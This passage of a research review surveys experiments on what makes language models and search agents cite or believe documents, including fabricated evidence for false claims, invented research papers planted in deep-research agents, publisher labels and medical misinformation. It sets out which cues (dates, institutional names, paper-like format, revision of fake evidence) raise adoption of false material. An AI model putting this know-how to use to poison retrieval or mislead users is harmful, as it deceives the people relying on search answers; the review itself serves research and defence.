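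The line announcing the question is the most informative of these edits, because it made models agree with the passage more often without adding evidence or changing the argument. The sentence that made the answer obvious is harder to interpret, because it changed what the passage claimed as well as its subject. "Relevance" in this study covers both addressing the right question and stating an answer to it plainly. In the lighthouse report, a title that mentions the rebuilding would be relevant in the first sense, and an opening sentence that gives the date of the rebuilding would be relevant in the second.

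To test the effect of more information without changing the argument, the researchers added six sentences that were related to the general topic but not to the question. For instance, a passage about how praying mantises hunt gained a sentence about their body parts and another about their camouflage. The equivalent in the lighthouse report would be adding the height of the tower. The result suggests that models don't reward detail for its own sake, but it can't show how they would respond to a relevant detail, such as an exact date for the rebuilding.

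The scientific references have a similar limit. The edit that added them was meant to keep the passage's content unchanged, so they added no new findings.

Other features of the study also limit how well its results apply to today's search agents. All five models date from 2023 or earlier. They received plain text without web addresses, publication dates or page headings, so they had little information about who had published a passage. They were given only two passages at a time and had to answer yes or no, whereas a real assistant could explain the disagreement.

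When the researchers showed a model a single passage and asked it to rate the source's credibility from one to five, the ratings had little relation to the passage's win-rate. A model can evidently give a passage a poor rating and still follow it when answering a question. Asking a model what it finds convincing is therefore a poor way to learn which passages will influence its answers.

### A larger share of the answer

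Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *GEO*. They studied how website owners could make AI answers feature their pages more prominently, which they called generative engine optimisation, and found that adding statistics, quotations or citations to a page helped.

For each query, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and edited one of them in nine different ways. They then measured the page's visibility, meaning how much of the answer cited it:

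share of a page = words in sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer

The researchers' main measure also gives more weight to sentences near the top of the answer. They scaled the five pages' shares to sum to 100, so one page can gain only if others lose.

An unedited page had an average visibility score of 19.3. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2 and adding citations to 24.6. The 41% gain from quotations became the widely repeated claim that optimisation can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Making the prose more fluent, without adding any detail, raised the score to 24.7, about as much as adding statistics or citations did. On Perplexity, a commercial product, statistics raised the score from 24.1 to 26.2, a gain of about 9%.

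A page can take up much of an answer without persuading the model. Suppose an assistant writes 50 words about the lighthouse and uses 30 of them to explain that a harbour-board report gives 3 October 1887, but that the council's date is more reliable. The report's share of the answer is 60%, which is higher than the share for the council's page, even though the assistant rejected the report's date.

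The two studies also added different kinds of detail. Wan, Wallace and Klein added sentences that did not address the question, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model insert statistics wherever the page's argument allowed. In one example, a page about whether robots should replace human workers gained a figure for the growth of robotics over the previous decade, and its visibility rose by 65.5%. A model summarising five pages has to report something from each, and a figure on the subject provides that material. Martinez's survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), points out that no strong check ensured that the added statistics were true.

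Adding keywords raised win-rates in ConflictingQA but lowered visibility in the optimisation study, from 19.3 to 17.7. This makes sense if extra keywords help a model identify a passage as relevant to the question but add no new information for its answer.

The gains in visibility were also hard to reproduce. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested many of the same edits, including added statistics and citations, on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. They measured whether the model cited an edited document earlier than the original. According to Martinez, only 3 of the 54 combinations of edit and subject area produced a significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. Moving a document higher in the list of results had a much larger effect than any edit to its text. The two teams measured different things, since a page can fill more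 of an answer without being cited first, but a strong and general preference for statistics should have appeared in both measures.

These experiments all begin after the search has found the document. In SAGEO Arena, an experiment Martinez describes, edited pages had to pass through retrieval and reranking before a model saw them. Editing only the body text made a page about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 16% less likely to be in the top 10 after reranking. The final citation rate fell by 6%. Evidently, an edit that makes a page more quotable can weaken its match with the query. Fit has no such drawback, because a close match helps a document both enter the candidate set and be chosen from it. Across 45 studies, Martinez found relevance and position to be the two most reproducible influences on which sources a model uses.

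### Pages that differ in one feature

Most edits change several things at once. Adding a statistic, for example, also makes a page longer. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, tried to avoid this with pairs of product reviews that differed in one feature and matched in length to within 5%. They replaced the names of brands and publishers with invented ones, so that the models could not rely on reputation, and showed each pair in both orders. Six models each read the pairs and answered a shopper's question, for 252,000 trials in all. The researchers recorded which review the model cited first.

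The researchers report odds ratios. In this design, an odds ratio of 9 means that a model cited the stronger review first nine times as often as the weaker one, or in 90% of trials. A value of 1 means no preference. Values above 10,000 mean only that the model cited one review first in nearly every trial.

| The stronger review | Odds ratios across the six models | Models with a significant effect |
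|---|---|---|
| Covers the right product | 221 to over 10,000 | All six |
| States the price | 6.26 to over 10,000 | All six |
| Gives technical specifications | 8.63 to over 10,000 | At least four |
| Contains the key terms of the question | 5.99 to 40.0 | At least four |
| Covers the product in more depth | 3.98 to over 10,000 | At least four |
| Uses sections instead of dense paragraphs | 0.78 to 1.68 | Three at most |

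Detail clearly mattered here, and length can't explain the effect. If a review kept its length after losing its specifications, other words must have replaced them, so the models preferred specifications to filler. This is stronger evidence that detail matters than anything in ConflictingQA or the optimisation studies.

The experiment still doesn't separate detail from fit, because someone choosing a vacuum cleaner wants to know its price and suction power, and a review that omits them answers the question less well. It shows that models prefer detail a reader would need, but not that they prefer exact figures to round ones or would accept a false figure over a true one, since the paired reviews agreed on the facts. As in the optimisation studies, citing a page first is different from accepting its claims. The three researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells software to marketing departments,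 and designed the study to help companies win citations.

### Better evidence for the same false claim

The experiments above used mostly genuine material. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, with a different Wan as lead author) tested models with fabricated evidence supporting false claims. Its dataset, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas, which GPT-4.1 derived from real news articles. Easy claims contain obvious errors, while hard ones stay close to the article but change its meaning, for example by leaving out important context.

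GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim, then criticised and revised them over several rounds. The researchers showed each claim and its evidence to six models, including one tested both with and without reasoning, and asked them to rate their belief in the claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table gives GPT-5's average scores and some properties of the evidence across the whole collection.

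| Evidence shown | Belief in easy claims | Belief in hard claims | Average words per piece | Pieces with a date | Pieces naming one of five major news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 | – | – | – |
| First draft | 1.26 | 1.72 | 22.7 | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| After one revision | 2.39 | 3.57 | 41.8 | 35.4% | 17.4% |
| After three revisions | 2.86 | 3.91 | 50.6 | 43.8% | 26.5% |

The first drafts addressed the right claim and supported it, but GPT-5 believed the hard claims slightly less with these drafts than with no evidence. Fit to the question was therefore not enough to persuade GPT-5 of these claims. One revision then more than doubled the score, so something about the revised evidence did persuade it.

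Detail may have made the evidence more persuasive, since dates became about nine times as common after one revision. But the evidence also became nearly twice as long and named news outlets more often. The revisions moved it from the style of social media comments toward that of credible journalism. They also removed statements that conflicted with well-known facts, which made the evidence more consistent and harder to refute. Because these changes happened together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

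The table gives some reason to doubt that dates and famous names caused most of the rise in belief. After one revision, most of the rise had already happened, yet about 65% of the pieces still had no date and 83% named none of the five outlets. However, each claim came with three pieces of evidence, and a single date among them might be enough to raise belief. Other names, places and quantities are also details, and the researchers did not count those.

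The revised evidence had a large effect on both hard and easy claims. Scores rose by 1.97 points for hard claims, which a model can less easily reject from prior knowledge, and by 1.67 points for easy ones. The increase should have been much larger for hard claims if difficulty of refutation fully explained the result, so that explanation isn't sufficient either. The main difference is that easy claims started lower and ended just below the midpoint of the scale.

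The number of supporting documents mattered less than one might expect, since a single piece of evidence from the third round raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4% on average. The method also worked on false claims from 16 existing collections of real misinformation, where GPT-5's average score rose from 1.65 without evidence to 3.02 after three revisions.

In all of these tests, the models judged a claim after seeing material that supported it, with no genuine document to compare it against. The test by Yu and colleagues in which only one of ten search results mentioned the invented subject was similar in this respect. A score of 4 might partly mean that the evidence supports the claim, whatever the model would say in other circumstances. The experiment can't show whether a model would believe refined evidence over an honest page that contradicted it.

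But the effect extended beyond the ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for practical advice related to the false claims, such as whether to get vaccinated, adding the evidence changed 29% of its recommendations. People might not have done much better at spotting the fabrications. Two misinformation experts, who were asked not to look anything up, gave 200 pieces of the evidence an average credibility score of 3.79 out of 5.

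The effect of the details also depended on what came before them. GPT-5's belief fell when the same evidence followed another model's account of what the evidence was probably meant to do, a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding.

### Market data with nothing true in it

If detail persuades models because of the information it carries, false figures about the right subject should work only when a model mistakes them for true ones, and useless figures should not work at all. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Pranav Aggarwal, 2026) tested the second prediction with questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. (A different Aggarwal was lead author of the optimisation study.) A model could give a probability, search for more information, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal counted every probability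 as a commitment and declining as the correct response.

Twelve models saw 24 such questions with different panels of market data. With a panel of a few figures, they committed 24.5% of the time. A full panel of real data, with technical indicators such as moving averages, raised this to 37.6%. Aggarwal then replaced six of the indicators with values from another date, and the rate was 38.3%. When every figure came from another date, it was 36.8%.

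On average, the models committed about as readily on a panel with no true figures as on a real one. The difference was −0.8 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.5 to +2.7. Aggarwal treats differences within 5 points as equivalent, but chose that margin after seeing the first estimate.

This pooled result is weaker than it looks because five of the twelve models never changed their behaviour. Four never committed on any panel and one always did. These five show no difference between real and false data, so including them pulls the average toward zero. One of the four, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable output 75% of the time, which Aggarwal counted as not committing. Among the seven models that did vary, replacing the six indicators raised commitment by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +5.4, which does not rule out a difference of 5 points.

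Even this smaller average combines increases for some models with decreases for others. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect of the full panel. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the full real panel and 70.8% with the altered one. The rates were 0.0%, 45.8% and 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.0%, 12.5% and 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Together, these three models committed 8 more times with the altered panels than with the real ones. The total for all seven models that varied rose by only 2, so the other four together must have committed about 6 fewer times.

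The apparent preference for false data disappeared when Aggarwal replaced the whole panel. The three Claude models then committed 40.3% of the time, the same rate as on real data, compared with 1.4% on the short panel. Some models therefore seem to respond strongly to a full panel even when its figures are false, while others ignore the panel or commit regardless.

Aggarwal varied the number of indicators that seven models saw alongside questions about cryptocurrencies. The models committed to an answer 0.0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. Detail may not explain the whole increase, because a panel with more indicators also looks more professional.

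The other test, from Aggarwal's earlier work on shares, kept the amount of detail constant but removed its fit to the question. Models committed 6.5% of the time with no data, 54.0% with a full panel about the right company, and 3.5% with the same kind of panel about a different company. Detail therefore did not persuade the models when it was plainly about something else, which agrees with the result for off-question sentences in ConflictingQA. Aggarwal notes that the mismatch was visible, so the models may have rejected the panel as a mistake without considering whether it could answer the question.

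This experiment measures commitment, the models' willingness to offer a forecast, which differs from belief in a false claim. The full panel raised commitment by almost 48 points but made the models only slightly more certain of their forecasts. The probabilities they stated were on average 4.7 points away from 50% without data and 7.7 points away with the full panel. MisBelief found a large change in stated belief, so the two studies probably capture different effects, even though the fabricated material looked informative in both.

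### Exact detail on its own

None of these experiments changes how exact a claim is while keeping everything else the same. No published experiment appears to have done this with a false document competing against a genuine one, though a few others come close but also change something else.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) includes a comparison labelled "specificity and detail", in which a language model receives evidence from either a controlled experiment or a witness. The two sources deserve different levels of trust, so preferring the experiment would be reasonable even if both accounts were equally specific. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separately varies the detail and confidence of AI answers shown to human readers. But its more detailed answers add citations, facts and figures together, so their effects can't be separated.

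*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a more precise design. A language model reads a group conversation in which four sources give conflicting numerical estimates, then gives its own estimate. One source's figure appears as a bare claim, with a plausible method, or with the same method plus supporting statistics. Comparing the last two shows the effect of adding statistics. In another version, the statistics are impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a proportion near one half, a simple random sample of that size gives an interval about 4 points wide, so a model that checked the arithmetic would detect the error.

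Even this design varies the support for an estimate but not how exact the estimate is. In the lighthouse example, this would be like adding an account of how the harbour board established the date without changing the date. A test of exactness would change only "1887" to "3 October 1887".

The council's page would have to vary too. It gives the date as "the early 1890s", and a model might prefer the report only because the council's page is vague. If models chose a council page with an exact date as often as they chose the report, detail would give fabricated documents no special advantage, and honest publishers could remove part of the problem by being more exact where their records allow it.

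## Does looking authoritative make a false document more persuasive?

An exact date and a respectable name are both easy to add to a page. The invented lighthouse report has the harbour board's name on its cover and numbered headings inside. If an assistant prefers it to the council's page, the reason may be the name or the headings. To find out which, a researcher could credit the same report to a local hobbyist, or put the harbour board's name on a three-line forum post.

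Neither change would show whether it matters what the model learned about the publisher in training. "Harbour board" describes a type of institution, and a model can favour the type even if this particular board was never in its training data. But a model has learned a great deal about the BBC in training, so a fabricated page that uses the BBC's name also benefits from its reputation. Looking authoritative can therefore mean claiming to come from a certain publisher, resembling a certain kind of document, or using the name of a real publisher that the model learned about in training, and experiments rarely change only one of these.

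### Sixty versions of each false claim

Zhu and colleagues built MisKnow-Agent, a framework that varies the claimed publisher and the kind of document. It uses 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard set of questions for deep research agents. For each task, the researchers chose one false conclusion, and the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote it up in four styles, at three levels of institutional authority, with five invented publishers at each level. This produced 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all, and 5,933 of them passed the checks.

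The researchers kept a document only if five models with web access each classified it as false. Three of the five were the models that later ran the research agents. These three had therefore already identified every document as false when checking it was their only task. The experiment measured what happened when they came across the documents during other work.

The researchers tested two open frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, for a total of six combinations. By default, the false documents were research papers from high-authority publishers, and up to three could appear in a run. The researchers also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. Because they could not alter its search results, they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on.

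| Claimed publisher | Kind of document | Requested length in words | Adoption rate, six open combinations | Adoption rate, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High authority | Research paper | 1,200–2,000 | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | Research paper | 1,200–2,000 | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | Research paper | 1,200–2,000 | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority | Blog | 700–1,100 | 53.0% | 41% |
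| High authority | News article | 450–800 | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority | Short post | 120–300 | 37.5% | 28% |

The comparison between publishers is fairly well controlled, because DeepSeek-V4 Pro had instructions to change only the publisher's name, the web address and the type of outlet, and to keep the quality of the writing and the density of terms and figures the same at every level. Low-authority papers did worse than high-authority ones in all six combinations. The difference between high and medium authority is much less certain. Each average rests on about 600 reports, so a gap of 3.3 points could easily be chance, and with WebThinker two of the three models adopted slightly more from medium-authority publishers.

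In the open systems, then, changing a claim's publisher from a famous institute to a hobbyists' forum or something similar reduced its adoptions by about a quarter.

Two details of the design make that loss hard to interpret. First, the researchers asked for invented institutions, but their examples at the high level include an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" and an "ETH Zurich Institute for Theoretical Catalysis". These made-up centres carry the names of real, famous universities, so some of the advantage may come from what the models learned about MIT and ETH. Second, every version of a claim had to repeat the same supporting facts, which in the chemistry example included an endorsement from a 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis*. Even the forum's version therefore cited a leading journal, which would narrow the gap between publishers. This is one task of 100, and others may rely less on outside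 endorsements.

### Papers, posts and length

Adoption rates differed by 23.5 points between papers and posts, and by 14.8 points between high- and low-authority publishers. Papers had the highest adoption rate and posts the lowest in all six combinations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than the publisher's authority.

But the styles also differed in length, and adoption fell in exactly the same order as length. They differed in density too. All versions kept the main figures of the false claim, but a paper also had methods, results and a list of references, whereas a post stated its numbers bluntly and cited nothing. The 23.5-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of length, detail, references and academic format.

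Blogs beat news articles by 9 points on average, and in five of the six combinations, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models simply followed the prestige of a format. The blogs were also longer, and they explained the claim, while the news articles mostly reported it. The result therefore fits an effect of explanation or length better than an effect of prestige, although these blogs were technical notes under the name of a leading institute, which made them more prestigious than most blogs.

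Length could also make a paper easier for an agent to find, because a longer paper has more passages that might match a query. Zhu and colleagues separate retrieval from later adoption only for high-authority papers, so their figures for the open systems can't show whether this happened. Gemini received the documents as files and did not have to find them on the web, yet its results followed the same order, from 54% for papers down to 28% for posts. At least for Gemini, then, easier retrieval from the web does not explain why papers did better.

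The researchers changed one feature at a time, so they report no results for a low-authority post, which is probably the most common kind of doubtful page on the web. Their low-authority documents were formal papers credited to publishers such as a software enthusiasts' forum, and their posts were chatty messages from renowned research centres. Both combinations are unusual, and a model might treat an ordinary forum post quite differently from either.

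Gemini's rate fell by 38 points between medium- and low-authority papers, to 8%, while the rate in the open systems fell by 11.5 points. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini regularly cites pages where anyone can post, so it does not avoid low-status sites in general. It may apply more scrutiny to files supplied by users, or it may have responded to the mismatch between a formal paper and its source, a hobbyists' forum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it is hard to know whether a result from one closed product would hold for others.

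### Rank, quantity and the choice of system

A false paper's position in the search results had little effect on the adoption rate. The rate was 66.2% when the false papers came first, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they came last. No single combination varied by more than 6 percentage points. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' results for whole documents, but not with Luo's results for a swapped brand name.

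In the open systems, adding more false documents after the first made little difference. With no false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. The average rate was 54.7% with one document, 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. But Gemini's rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56%. All the Gemini figures in the table come from runs with up to three documents, so they overstate the effect of a single fabricated paper on Gemini.

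The choice of system made about as much difference as the choice between a paper and a post. With high-authority papers, DeerFlow's rates averaged 67% (76% on Intern-S1-Pro, 65% on DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 60% on Qwen3.5-397B), while WebThinker's averaged 55%. DeerFlow passes retrieved documents along more or less whole, while WebThinker compresses them and drafts its report section by section, which gives a false claim more chances to drop out. The gap between the systems was statistically significant only on Intern-S1-Pro. Most of that gap arose because WebThinker retrieved the false papers less often, and little of it came from how WebThinker treated them afterwards.

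There is no clear sign that DeepSeek-V4 Pro was especially susceptible to its own prose, although it wrote the false documents, helped verify them, powered some of the agents and judged all the reports. It had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker, at 60%, but not in DeerFlow.

### A name and nothing else

To isolate the effect of a document's claimed publisher, a researcher has to remove every other cue in its appearance. An early step towards this, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024), labelled each retrieved document as written by a person or an AI. The labels changed which documents the three tested models cited, and the models tended to favour those labelled as human. Tan and colleagues found the same year that models prefer text written by language models. These findings are compatible because one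 concerns the label on a document and the other its wording. Neither shows that a model will accept a false claim because of who supposedly wrote it.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name much more fully. They made 7,440 pairs of descriptions of invented people, buildings, companies and events. The descriptions in each pair differ in a single fact, such as a person's nationality or an organisation's headquarters. Both versions are equally plausible, and a model cannot have learned the answer because the subjects do not exist. Each description is a plain table, so prose style cannot influence a model. The researchers then credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user.

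The model chooses between the two facts, and the researchers read off the probability it gives to each. Their measure is the change that the sources make:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose one table dates a lighthouse to 1887 and another dates it to 1892, and a model gives 1887 a probability of 0.48. The researchers then attribute the 1887 table to a "Harbour Registry" and the 1892 table to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.60. The preference for the registry is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias the model had toward 1887 itself. The researchers also showed every pair of tables in both orders, as in the win-rate tests by Wan, Wallace and Klein.

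All 13 open-weight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they preferred government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, with named people and social media users close together at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, even though both numbers are easy to invent. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

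A consistent ranking of sources doesn't always reflect strong preferences. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, Schuster and colleagues report that crediting a table to a government agency gave it a 29.6-point advantage over a table with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one credited to a social media user. This model's preference depended mostly on whether a table had a source at all. Repeating the less favoured source's table also reversed the ranking in every model.

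Forcing the models to pick an answer could have created preferences that would not appear in normal use, so the researchers added a third option, that the question can't be answered. When the tables included sources, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%, even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct. The models again split 11 to 2 over the hierarchy.

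When asked directly which source was more credible, the models stated a stronger preference than their behaviour showed, but in the same direction, in 139 of 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 38, the stated preference went the opposite way. Wan, Wallace and Klein saw a larger mismatch in 2024, when a model's credibility ratings had little to do with which passage it followed.

These experiments isolate the effect of the claimed publisher about as well as a test can, but they are far from real use. The models are fairly small, and newer generations have replaced them. They did not search, reason step by step or write an answer, and they were given a pair of bare tables rather than a page of search results. In a real set of candidate documents, a government label would be only one influence on the model's choice, alongside relevance, detail and what the model learned in training.

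### True facts on disreputable pages

How trustworthy a page looks can have surprisingly little effect on search agents that do read prose. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool of 12 systems with a simulator that writes one document of about 100 words for each query. The simulator controls whether the document looks trustworthy, is relevant and has correct facts. In each scenario, the researchers varied one of these properties so that none, half or all of the documents had it, while all of them had the other two.

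Documents meant to look untrustworthy came from web domains on a public list of misleading sites and were written as sensational clickbait. One such page about the composer Debussy called his orchestration scandalous and said readers would not believe it. The signs were clear enough that human annotators who checked a sample of 50 documents agreed with the intended trust label 96.4% of the time.

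Several small search agents were unaffected by how reputable their sources looked. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly whether all of its sources looked reputable or none did. The effect on OpenAI's models was larger. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 22.5% of the time when every page looked disreputable, up from 14.0%. On the high setting, it kept searching for better sources and reached its limit of 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%. The GPT-5 models also named particular sources in their queries more often. The accuracy of DR-Tulu, an open deep research model, fell from 59.8% to 40.9%, mostly because it more often failed to produce a properly formatted answer.

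The disreputable pages were accurate, which changes how one should read these numbers. Search-R1 got its questions right by using them, and GPT-5-mini gave up answers that it could have had. Rousseau and colleagues argue that an agent should not have to rely on a source that looks unreliable, and they built a score to match:

- A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
- Declining to answer, or running out of searches, earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of trustworthy documents times the share of relevant ones times the share of correct ones.

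If every page looks disreputable, ρ is 0 and declining to answer scores as much as a correct answer. If half the pages do, declining scores 0.5. There is a case for scoring this way, since an agent can see how a page looks but not whether it is true. A user who wanted the answer might reasonably disagree.

DeepStress doesn't show whether a false page is more persuasive when it looks trustworthy, which is the comparison that matters most for fabricated documents. All of its disreputable-looking pages had correct facts, so there were no false ones to compare with the reputable-looking false pages. It also changed the web domain and the writing style together, so the effect of the claimed publisher can't be separated from the effect of the kind of document.

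Agents were less likely to reject a false page than an irrelevant one. DR-Tulu gave a confident wrong answer 59.1% of the time when every document was relevant but false, and 33.8% of the time when every document was irrelevant. SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent, declined to answer in 15.2% of cases with false pages and 38.0% with irrelevant ones.

Looking authoritative did little to make a false document persuasive when the model already knew the facts. GPT-5-mini on its medium setting still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly when every page it found was false, compared with 65.5% when it had no documents. But the false pages contained obvious errors, such as calling Debussy a seventeenth-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. A fabricated document with one plausible error would be harder for a model to reject.

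### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

The best-known evidence that models defer to authority comes from medicine. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Models accepted 46.1% of false claims in hospital discharge notes and 8.9% of those in social media posts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Reuters headlined its report *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, went further in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, saying that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

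The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because the notes and the posts contained different false claims. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. For the social media posts, physicians picked 140 examples of health misinformation from more than 760 posts on two public forums. Science-Based Medicine wrongly says that the same false claims appeared in both styles, which would have been a much better test.

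The false claims in the discharge notes and the social media posts differ in ways that should affect how persuasive they are. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is dangerous but sounds like ordinary advice. The social media set included a claim about putting garlic in the rectum. Widely circulated rumours also attract corrections, which a model may have read in training, whereas nobody had written about a recommendation that a physician made up for the study. The one false sentence in a discharge note is also surrounded by genuine instructions.

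The third set of texts, which news coverage mostly left out, consisted of 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and checked, each containing a false claim. These presumably read much more like medical writing than like Reddit posts, yet models accepted few of the false claims. If a clinical style were enough to make models accept a false claim, they should have accepted them about as often in the scenarios as in the notes.

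A better-controlled comparison within the same study found a far smaller effect. When the researchers added a statement that a senior clinician endorsed each claim, acceptance rose from 32% to 35%, according to Science-Based Medicine. The endorsement may not account for all of that increase. In the examples Science-Based Medicine quotes, the researchers ask whether the plain version contains anything incorrect, but whether the endorsed statement is correct, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would reject the first and accept the second. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance to 11.9%, so crude claims of support seem to make many models more likely to reject a statement.

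The endorsement also had no noticeable effect on the social media claims, though it raised acceptance in the notes and the clinical scenarios. Perhaps a senior clinician's approval is more believable for a hospital recommendation than for a Reddit rumour.

All of these figures are averages over very different models. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives a rate of 10.6% for GPT-4o, and HCPLive gives 63.6% for the small Gemma 3 4B. The study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to a commentary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, although Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and just over a million prompts. The models checked one text for errors, with no search and no competing source. Their task was easier than a search agent's because the question indicated that something might be wrong.

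Other evidence on style is mixed. *MedFact* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese medical texts, found that models recognised errors more easily in text written like typical misinformation than in text written like an encyclopedia. Here too, the errors themselves may have differed, since misinformation tends to exaggerate. But style made less difference when the models had to identify the incorrect passage instead of judging the whole text. Style may influence a quick overall judgement but matter less when a model has to examine individual statements.

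*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested whether tone helped explain why some models wrongly flagged genuine celebrity news as fake more often than genuine hard news. Rewriting the articles in a different style did not fix the problem. GPT-5.2 had flagged 11 of 50 genuine articles. After the rewrite, it cleared 2 of those and flagged 7 others, so its error rate rose from 22% to 32%. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected three mistakes but made three others, so its error rate stayed at 10%. The sample was small, and the test covered true stories that models rejected, not false ones that they accepted. Still, it is one of the few tests that changed the style while trying to keep the content the same, and the effect was small and inconsistent.

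### Publishers that a model already knows

Most of these studies deliberately avoided real publishers. Schuster and colleagues explain why by citing a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Even if people generally rank below newspapers, a specific person can be more credible than a specific newspaper. Using invented names lets researchers test how a model treats a category of source, and removes the knowledge that would make it treat *Pravda* and Oppenheimer differently.

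| Study and comparison | What the researchers changed | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Claimed publisher, by type | Almost nothing | Consistent order, with sizes that vary by model |
| Zhu and colleagues, high and low authority | Claimed publisher | Real university names in some high-authority cases | 14.8 points in open systems, 46 in Gemini |
| Zhu and colleagues, papers and posts | Kind of document | Length, density, references | 23.5 points in open systems, 26 in Gemini |
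| Rousseau and colleagues | Claimed publisher and style together | The facts were always true | From no effect to frequent refusal |
| Omar and colleagues, notes and posts | Kind of document | The false claims themselves | 37.2 points |
| Omar and colleagues, clinician's endorsement | A claimed endorser | Wording of the question | About 3 points |

Except for Gemini's reaction to low-authority publishers, the large effects come from comparisons where a lot changed at once. The results support a moderate advantage for documents attributed to an institutional publisher. They also show that long, paper-like documents do better than short posts, but not that the academic look is the reason.

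None of the comparisons in the table tests whether a real, familiar name is more persuasive than an invented one of the same type. Related work suggests that it might be. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dai and colleagues, which found that political bias in choosing sources strongly affected which news articles models cited. They also cite a 2026 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that agents consistently favour some sources over others of the same type in news, research and online shopping. Researchers have studied a similar question about citations and prestigious journals, which is covered under references and identifiers. But a model that prefers an outlet's genuine articles won't necessarily accept a false claim because it carries that outlet's name.

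The missing experiment would separately test two versions of the lighthouse report against the council's page, one credited to an invented maritime museum and the other to a famous real one. If models chose the report more often when it carried the famous name, a fabricator could gain that advantage just by adding the name, since the text would be the same whether or not the museum was involved.

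## Do references and identifiers make a false claim more believable?

Besides its exact date and the harbour board's name, the invented lighthouse report has a file number and two references. In an honest document, these let a reader check a claim without trusting the author. An archivist can use a file number to find the right folder. A reader can use a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article, to find the article even after its web address changes.

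References and identifiers only help someone who checks them. Anyone can type a file number. If a document cites a harbour board file to show that a lighthouse reopened in 1887, a language model reads the same text whether or not the file exists, so the number alone is no evidence for the claim. A search agent could open a link, but it would have to choose to, and many archives aren't online.

### Three ways an identifier can fail

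An archivist who looks up the report's file number may find that the board has no file with that number. Or the number may belong to a real file on an unrelated subject, such as dredging the harbour, or to one about the lighthouse that doesn't mention a reopening in 1887.

A catalogue search would expose the missing file, and a glance at the cover would expose the dredging file, but someone would have to read the lighthouse file to find that it doesn't support the date. On the web, the same failures are a dead link, a link to an unrelated page, and a link to a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. Guo's CiteShade experiments, in which models credited wrong answers to trusted sources, dealt with the last kind.

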